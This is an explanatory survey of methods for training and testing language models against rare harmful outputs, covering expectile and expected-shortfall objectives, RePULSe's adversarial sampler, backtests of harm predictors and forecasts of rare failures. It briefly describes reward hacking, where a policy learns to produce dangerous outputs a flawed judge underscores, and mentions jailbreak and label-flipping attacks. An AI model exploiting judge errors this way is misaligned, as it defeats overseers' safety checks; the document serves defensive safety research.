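When harm is yes-or-no, the gradient of expected shortfall can be exactly zero. If 30% of outputs are catastrophic, the worst 10% are all catastrophic, and a slightly safer policy has the same expected shortfall. An expectile's gradient never reaches zero in this case, but at τ = 0.9999 and a risk of 10% it is only a hundredth of the gradient of average harm, so it would probably be sensible to increase τ gradually too.

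The results below are average scores for continuations of the worst prompts among 5,000 in the test data, with signs reversed so that lower is better. They are raw classifier outputs, so they can be negative.

| Task | Original model | Ordinary RLHF | Trained on the worst outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 2.61 | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | −0.35 | −1.69 | −2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | −1.66 | −2.56 | −2.83 |
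| Film reviews, GPT-J | 2.67 | 1.51 | 1.11 |

Training on the worst outputs helped in every case. The GPT-2 film results varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the new method, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data. Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Focusing on the worst 20% of outputs instead of the worst 40% raised both the average reward and the perplexity.

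"Worst" refers to the prompts here. A prompt that begins with an angry review usually leads to a low-scoring continuation, so the method mostly gives the model extra training on hard prompts. A model could do well on these averages and still produce something vile once in 10,000 responses to an easy prompt.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the problem of rare outputs by considering the worst fraction of possible answers to each prompt separately. They also trained one model to cover many levels of caution, so a user can choose the level when running it. A small added network converts the chosen level into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. Another network learns the threshold at which the worst outputs begin for each prompt and level.

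Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained it at five levels, from the worst 10% to the worst 90%, and tested it at levels in between. One task was to reduce harmfulness across 19 categories. The figures are average harm over the worst 20% and worst 80% of outputs, again with lower values better:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained for safety | 2.83 | 2.38 |
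| Trained on the worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Adjustable model | −8.54 | −9.19 |
| Separate model trained for each test level | −8.58 | −9.21 |

The models trained on the worst 90% and the worst 10% both used Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Training on the worst 90%, which is close to training on the average, left a far worse tail and didn't improve the broader average in this task. Film reviews showed a trade-off. The model trained on the worst 10% gave a higher probability of positive sentiment over the worst 20% of outputs (0.66 against 0.29) but a lower one over the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89). Those figures had standard deviations of about 0.25, so they are only suggestive.

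The adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones on the scores used in training. On the harmfulness task at the 20% level, a larger language model acting as an independent judge preferred the separately trained model in 56.4% of comparisons. Telling the original model in its prompt how cautious to be worked much less well.

The smallest tail in this work was 10%. Training on it multiplies the weight of any output by at most ten, so a catastrophe with a probability of one in 10,000 makes up only a thousandth of the tail.

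A developer can also set targets for particular quantiles. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) add terms to the reward so that the model meets chosen quantile constraints on one kind of score or several at once. They report that this improved the tails in conversation and code generation and maintained overall quality. Such a constraint does not depend on how severe the harm is beyond the chosen quantile.

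Other work leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a finished model so that limits on its tail hold for human as well as automated judgements of harm. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent a tail-risk budget to use across the steps of a task.

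### Errors in the harm score

Training on the tail also magnifies mistakes in the scores. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses a learner that minimises expected shortfall while an adversary flips some of the human preference labels. The paper's bound on the learner's total performance loss has one part due to ordinary uncertainty and another due to the flipped labels. Shrinking the tail from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100.

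The flipped labels may all concern outcomes in the tail, which get the full extra weight. The proposed remedy is to give less weight to the comparisons the learner is most uncertain about, because a false label does the most damage there. The proofs are for small decision problems with simple reward functions. The mechanism should also apply to expectiles, given Delbaen's bound on the effect of scoring errors.

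Judge errors are a bigger problem when training a policy than when training a harm predictor. If a judge wrongly gives low harm scores to some kind of dangerous output, a predictor copies the mistake, but a policy can learn to produce more of that output. Liu and colleagues mention this risk, known as reward hacking, as a limitation of their experiments.

### Failures that never appear in training

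All of these methods learn from outputs the policy has already produced. If a catastrophic output is too rare to appear among those outputs, training can lower its probability only indirectly, by raising the probabilities of other outputs or by discouraging something similar.

Even with exact gradients, training slows as a failure becomes rarer. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable score that controls the probability p of a harm of 1. The gradient of the mean harm with respect to that score is p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, reducing p from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900 steps, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the one before.

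A high τ can offset this slowdown. With an exact gradient, reducing p from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 takes about 15 steps at τ = 0.9999 instead of 90,000. A much larger penalty in the ordinary mean would do the same. But if the gradient is estimated from batches of 256 outputs, only one batch in 390 would contain the failure by the end, and reweighting cannot help in batches without it.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing samples directly. Its method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce bad outputs that the first one might produce. The first model learns from its own outputs in the usual way, with an added loss that lowers its probability of producing the outputs the second model finds.

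The second model's target distribution is the first model's probability for each output, multiplied by exp(t · harm) and rescaled. The exponential factor favours harmful outputs, and the original probability keeps the search on outputs that the first model might give. As the first model improves, the target shifts to the remaining failures.

That target distribution connects RePULSe to exponential weighting, because the gradient of R = (1/t) · log E[exp(t · x)] is 1/t times the average of g over the same distribution. So if the second model sampled exactly from the target, the added loss would lower R for each prompt, and RePULSe would combine average reward with exponential weighting.

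Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on the small model DistilGPT2, with the prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens (words or parts of words). With answers this short, they could calculate the exact probability of producing a swear word from a fixed list. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

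They then trained two larger models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Answers were limited to 20 tokens for SmolLM and 100 for Llama. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by reading examples. Every method could draw the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model only half as often.

RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad outputs, particularly where that probability was already low. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated jailbreak attack, but that test used only ten prompts.

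RePULSe did better than two of the comparison methods when bad outputs were rare. One was REINFORCE with an extra exponential penalty for low rewards, which gives bad outputs more weight but does not search for them. The other used RePULSe's added loss but drew the candidate bad outputs from the main model. A good part of RePULSe's benefit therefore came from finding failures, not just from penalising them more.

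RePULSe's second model has to find some bad outputs before it can learn to produce more, and Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder if the main model starts out safe. Their comparison also favoured RePULSe because the main models had nearly converged. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell well behind because it made only half as many updates. At a larger scale, keeping the second model would be dangerous because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

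### What would carry over to an expectile objective

The expectile gradient is valid for a language model without modification. An output is a complete answer, its harm is the score of that answer, and g is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. The robot experiments give little evidence about whether training with this gradient works well.

RePULSe's second model could supply the missing samples. If it produced catastrophes far more often than the main model, the program could correct the weights as it would for oversampled training data.

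The correction would be much messier here, though, because the weight for an answer is its probability under the main model divided by its probability under the second, and this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the two models differ by 10% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 14,000 over 100 tokens. A few answers could then dominate the estimate. RePULSe uses similar weights and worked with answers of up to 100 tokens, but nobody has tested them with an expectile, where errors in the weights would also shift e.

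A network like Liu and colleagues' threshold network could instead predict the expectile of harm for each prompt. It can be trained with the ordinary expectile loss, and it would avoid estimating e from a handful of answers. But when harm is yes-or-no, training with a separate expectile for each prompt would neglect the most dangerous prompts, because their expectiles are already close to 1. By the factor given earlier, at τ = 0.9999 the training signal, relative to ordinary training, would be about 250,000 times stronger for a prompt with a one-in-10,000 risk than for one with a 10% risk. A single expectile over all prompts avoids this problem.

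Existing reward models would also need to change, because they typically combine usefulness and safety in a single score. An expectile objective needs the separate harm score described earlier, with usefulness as another term in training.

An expectile might then do better than expected shortfall, but this is a guess. The expectile uses every output in a batch, its gradient does not vanish when failures are common, and it performed best on all three robot tasks. But expected shortfall has already worked on several language models, including one with six billion parameters. When catastrophes are rarer than the chosen tail fraction, it also multiplies their weight by a constant, as an expectile does. In that case, if harm is yes-or-no, the two objectives push the policy in the same direction, and how the program finds failures probably matters more than which objective it uses.

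## Testing whether the trained model handles rare harm

A developer can first check the balance condition that defines an expectile by calculating both sides on held-out data. This test takes little compute, but a predictor that has learned nothing about individual outputs can pass it.

### Balance overall and within groups

For an output with harm x and prediction m, let

v = (1 − τ) · (m − x) if the prediction is too high, and −τ · (x − m) if it is too low

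The average of v is zero when the two sides balance and negative when the predictions are too low overall. *Elicitability and backtesting* (Nolde and Ziegel, 2016) uses this average to build backtests, which compare banks' risk forecasts with the losses that followed.

Suppose τ = 0.99, the labels are yes-or-no, and the held-out data contain 10,000 everyday requests and 10,000 chemistry requests. The network predicts 0.5 for every output.

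| Requests | Catastrophes | 0.99 × total underestimate | 0.01 × total overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 20 | 9.9 | 49.9 |
| Chemistry | 180 | 89.1 | 49.1 |
| All | 200 | 99 | 99 |

The predictions are perfectly balanced overall, but not within either group. The correct predictions are about 0.17 for everyday requests and 0.64 for chemistry requests, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 should flag the chemistry outputs, but it doesn't.

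To allow for chance, the developer can calculate

T = n · (average of v)² / (average of v²)

If the balance holds, T exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here T is 0 for all outputs together and 36 for the chemistry requests. With only 500 chemistry requests, nine of them catastrophic, T would be 1.8 and the same faulty predictor would pass. The 3.84 cut-off is also only rough with so few catastrophes. Nolde and Ziegel warn more generally that passing such a test does not show that a forecast is correct.

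A developer who worries only about underestimates can use a one-sided test, but the result then depends heavily on the starting assumption. If predictions are assumed to be high enough unless the data show otherwise, a model that underestimates is more likely to pass when the test set is small. For quantile forecasts, Nolde and Ziegel suggest that a prudent regulator would start from the opposite assumption and require the bank to disprove it. A perfectly accurate predictor would pass this stricter test only about 5% of the time, so the developer would have to make predictions somewhat higher than accuracy alone requires.

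Testing many groups also produces spurious failures, about one for every 20 groups at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which makes real faults harder to detect.

Getting predictions right for every group takes much more data than getting the overall level right. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) describes the standard goal, which is that within each group, predictions should be correct among all cases that received the same prediction. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, when the number of groups grows as the tolerated error ε shrinks, learning such a predictor takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers expectiles. Overall correctness needs only about 1/ε² examples, because a constant prediction is enough, as in the example. At ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 examples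 instead of a million, ignoring constants. Multicalibration also needs only about 1/ε² examples when the number of groups is fixed, so it makes sense to pick a few groups that matter and label them well.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) extends reliability diagrams to statistics such as expectiles. Here, the diagram plots each prediction against the actual expectile of harm among the outputs that received it. The faulty network has a single point, at 0.5 on both axes, which is on the diagonal, where a correct predictor's points should lie. The paper also splits the average loss into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the loss of the best constant prediction. The faulty network has no miscalibration, no discrimination and a loss of 0.00495. A network that gave each group its correct prediction would have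 a discrimination of 0.00096, which would lower the loss by 19%. A developer should report discrimination next to the balance test, because the balance test alone does not distinguish these two networks.

### Errors that come in runs

A predictor can be right on average over a month and still underestimate nearly every catastrophe in one week, perhaps because users have started sharing a new jailbreak. *Backtesting expectile: Disentangling unconditional coverage and independence properties* (De Ita Solis, Lu and colleagues, *Risk Sciences*, 2026) provides separate tests for average accuracy and for errors that cluster in time. According to the publisher's notice, *New backtests for improved expectile risk forecasts evaluation* (KeAi, 2026), earlier tests could reject sound forecasts at the wrong rate and often failed to detect bad ones.

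Their test of the average level is similar to T but simpler, since it checks only the overall balance. Their test of independence adapts the Box–Pierce test, which multiplies the number of observations by the sum of the squared correlations between each value and earlier ones. If 1,000 hourly averages of v had a correlation of 0.1 with the hour before, the result would be 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, well above the 3.84 cut-off for one time lag.

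The tests did well in simulations and were also applied to S&P 500 returns. The independence test assumes that each return is a predictable level plus a predictable spread times a random shock, and that the shocks all come from one distribution. Yes-or-no harm labels don't fit that assumption, so the average-level test should carry over to a harm predictor more easily than the independence test.

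Ordinary tests also assume that the developer decides in advance when to run them. A monitor that repeats a 5% test every day will eventually fail a sound predictor. The statistician Ruodu Wang describes an alternative called e-backtesting, which stays valid under repeated checks and has uses beyond banking. The monitor starts a score at 1 and multiplies it after each outcome by a factor that averages at most 1 if the predictions are high enough. A sound predictor's score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the monitor checks it.

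When harm x is never negative, a suitable quantity follows from the balance condition. If w is the weight ratio, the quantity is x/m when the prediction m is too high and 1 + w · (x − m)/m when it is too low. Its average is at most 1 exactly when m is at or above the expectile. For the chemistry requests, the quantity is 0 for a harmless output and 100 for a catastrophe. With 1% of the running score staked on each output, a harmless output multiplies the score by 0.99 and a catastrophe multiplies it by 1.99. At the true risk of 1.8%, the score would typically reach 20 after somewhat more than 1,000 outputs.

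### Misses at the same false-alarm rate

Correct balance does not show that asymmetric training beats neutral training with a moved threshold. A fair comparison of the two methods holds the number of false alarms equal.

Suppose the held-out data contain 100 catastrophes and 100,000 harmless outputs. At a threshold of one half, a network trained at τ = 0.99 misses 20 catastrophes and flags 2,000 harmless outputs, while a network trained at τ = 0.5 misses 60 and flags 50. The developer then lowers the second network's threshold until it also flags 2,000 harmless outputs. If it now misses 22 catastrophes, lowering the threshold has achieved nearly all of the apparent gain from training at τ = 0.99.

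The remaining difference of two could easily be luck. Perhaps the asymmetric network caught seven catastrophes that the neutral one missed, and the neutral one caught five that the asymmetric one missed. A fair coin would split 12 cases at least that unevenly 77% of the time. A split of 15 to 5 would be better evidence, since a fair coin would split 20 cases at least that unevenly only 4% of the time.

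Plotting the miss rate against the false-alarm rate shows this comparison at every threshold. The plot matters only at false-alarm rates the team can handle. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million outputs a day would have to review about 10,000 harmless ones. For graded scores, the vertical axis can show the total harm that the filter lets through.

Nolde and Ziegel recommend comparing forecasters by their average loss as well, because tests of balance alone can rank them unreasonably and may not reward a forecaster for using more information. In their scheme, a cautious regulator accepts a new method only if it is clearly better than the standard one, and rejects it if it is clearly worse or the comparison is inconclusive. For a harm filter, the standard method should be the neutral network with its odds already shifted.

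*Backtesting VaR and expectiles with realized scores* uses the loss to judge a single model without comparing it to others. But a low held-out loss is weak evidence that a model handles rare harm if the held-out data contain no catastrophes. On such data, a network that always predicts zero harm gets the lowest possible loss, zero.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30,000 clean trials only put the upper limit at about one in 10,000, which would still allow 100 failures a day at a million uses a day. If one of the 30,000 trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 6,300.

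Even these limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewordings of the same prompt are not independent. If failure depended only on the underlying request, 1,000 prompts with thirty rewordings each would count as 1,000 trials, and the limit would be 3 in 1,000. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

The same rule applies to a filter's miss rate, with n as the number of known catastrophes. A filter that catches all 60 catastrophes in a held-out set could still miss 5% of the catastrophes that occur in use.

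### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Plain sampling with n samples is bad at detecting outputs with probability below 1/n, as Wu and Hilton (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. To assess rarer failures, a developer needs to make an assumption or sample differently.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that the pattern among the riskiest queries in a small test continues to even riskier ones. For each query they estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer. In some cases they did this by drawing many answers and counting the harmful ones, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Forecasting rare behaviors*. They convert p to a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score, and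 fit a straight line. Extending the line to a fraction of 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed.

Suppose the fraction of queries above a given risk score falls tenfold whenever that score rises by 0.5, and one query in 1,000 scores above −2. A score of −2 corresponds to a 0.06% chance of a harmful answer. One query in 100,000 should then score above −1 (a 6.6% chance), and one in ten million above 0 (a 37% chance). A test of 1,000 queries could look reassuring even though much worse queries would turn up after release.

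Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify sources of error in such forecasts in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. One is fitting a line to only ten random points, which makes forecasts too high on average. This is safer than making them too low. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, their figures imply that the average forecast in the example would be about 0.46 too high on the risk score, or a probability of 18% instead of 6.6%.

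Curvature also contributes to the error. The forecast is too high if the fraction of riskier queries falls faster than the line, and too low if it falls more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum checked several scores on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the shape of the tail varied widely between scores and sample sizes. A single standard correction is therefore unlikely to work.

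The dangerous part of the error arises when the test contains no example of some type of failure. If a type makes up a fraction ε of queries, the chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among N later ones is about

exp(−mε) · (1 − exp(−Nε))

If a type of failure occurs in one query in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that a test of 10,000 queries will miss it and a deployment of a million will include it. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary failures, and the developer can't tell this from how well it fits. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest updating the forecast during deployment using the riskiest queries so far.

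### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also propose changing the model to make the forecast work better. Their forecastability loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the highest risk scores in a larger set of queries, averaged over several deployment sizes. Used alone, this loss often made models predictable by making them worse, so Schwarzer and Niekum block any part of the gradient that would raise a query's risk. Unlike an expectile loss, this objective rewards a tail with a regular shape, which need not be small.

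In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. Each test had 44 prompts and usually included none of these attacks, while the deployment set of 891 prompts averaged about three. In the second experiment, a policy had to cross an 8 × 8 grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. With 96 layouts in the test and 1,920 in deployment, the formula above gives an 82% chance that the trap layouts would appear only in deployment.

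The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast on passwords or layouts held out from training. The correction is a simple rescaling of the forecast.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | under 20 | 6 |
| Training directly against risk | under 20 | 15 |
| Training directly against risk, with correction | under 20 | 26 |
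| Forecastability loss | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability loss, with correction | about 75 | 52 |

Training with the forecastability loss also improved safety. In the password game, it and direct training both made the worst leak probability negligible, but the forecastability loss changed the model's ordinary behaviour less than a hundredth as much. On the grid, it shrank the policy's worst shortfall from the best possible result by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training.

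The benefit was much smaller on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Its forecast error shrank only 1.4-fold over three runs, partly because the error was smaller to begin with. The training data in both experiments included the rare type of failure. The method can therefore teach a model to handle a type of failure that a small test would miss, but there is no evidence that it helps with a type the developer has never collected examples of.

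### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues measure the tail risk within a single query by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference in probability. If a harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the less safe version, it counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. If half of 500 samples are harmful and each has that weight, the estimated probability of harm is one in 10,000, which is so low that 500 samples from the original model would probably have included no harmful answers.

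The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 plain samples. That many plain samples is too few to check estimates below about one in 10,000, so only the theory supports the method's smallest estimates.

The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could misjudge this probability by several orders of magnitude.

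They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups. Predicting risk on new topics would be harder.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), blend a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measure the failure rate in blends that fail often, and extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen3-4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling and outperformed the reweighting method. They scored the estimates on how well they separated prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from prompts that produced none, which is easier than estimating the failure rates accurately.

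A reader's comment on the post raises a serious objection to blending the original model with a less safe variant. If the original model's rare insult is "buffoon" and the variant prefers "numbskull", blending makes only "numbskull" more common, and the extrapolation misses "buffoon". Reweighting has a similar weakness in practice, since a few hundred samples from the altered model may not include the original model's kind of failure. Wu and Hilton tested the Alignment Research Center's approach, which models the network's internal activity. This approach needs no examples of failure, but it depends on the fitted distribution being right far out in the tail.

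A developer could use any of these estimates to compare a policy trained on an expectile with one trained on the average, as long as the queries and judge are the same for both. Reweighting also requires access to the model's parameters.

### From an observed failure to the next step

| What the test finds | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are too low overall | Gradient clipping moved the target, or catastrophes have become more common | Raise the cap, or correct the odds for the new base rate |
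| The overall balance holds but one group fails | The network cannot recognise the group, or saw few examples of it | Label more outputs from that group and retrain |
| Every balance test passes but discrimination is near zero | The network gives nearly everything the same prediction | Give it more informative inputs, or more distinct catastrophes |
| Underestimates come in runs | A new attack, or a change in how people use the model | Label recent outputs and retrain |
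| Misses match the neutral network's at the same false-alarm rate | The asymmetry only moved the threshold, or the loss weights faded | Use the neutral network with a lower threshold |
| Misses exceed the neutral network's at the same false-alarm rate | Heavy weights made learning noisier or weakened it | Train neutrally first, then adjust the odds |
| The test contains no failures | The model is safe, or the test is too small | Report the 3/n limit, then try reweighted sampling |
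| A larger test contains much worse cases than the forecast | The tail is not straight, or the small test lacked a type of failure | Inspect the worst cases and add their type to the test |
| Rewording a request changes its risk many times over | The test has too few wordings | Test many rewordings and report the worst |
| Two altered models give very different estimates | At least one rarely produces the original model's failures | Sample from several altered models, and treat low estimates as unproven |
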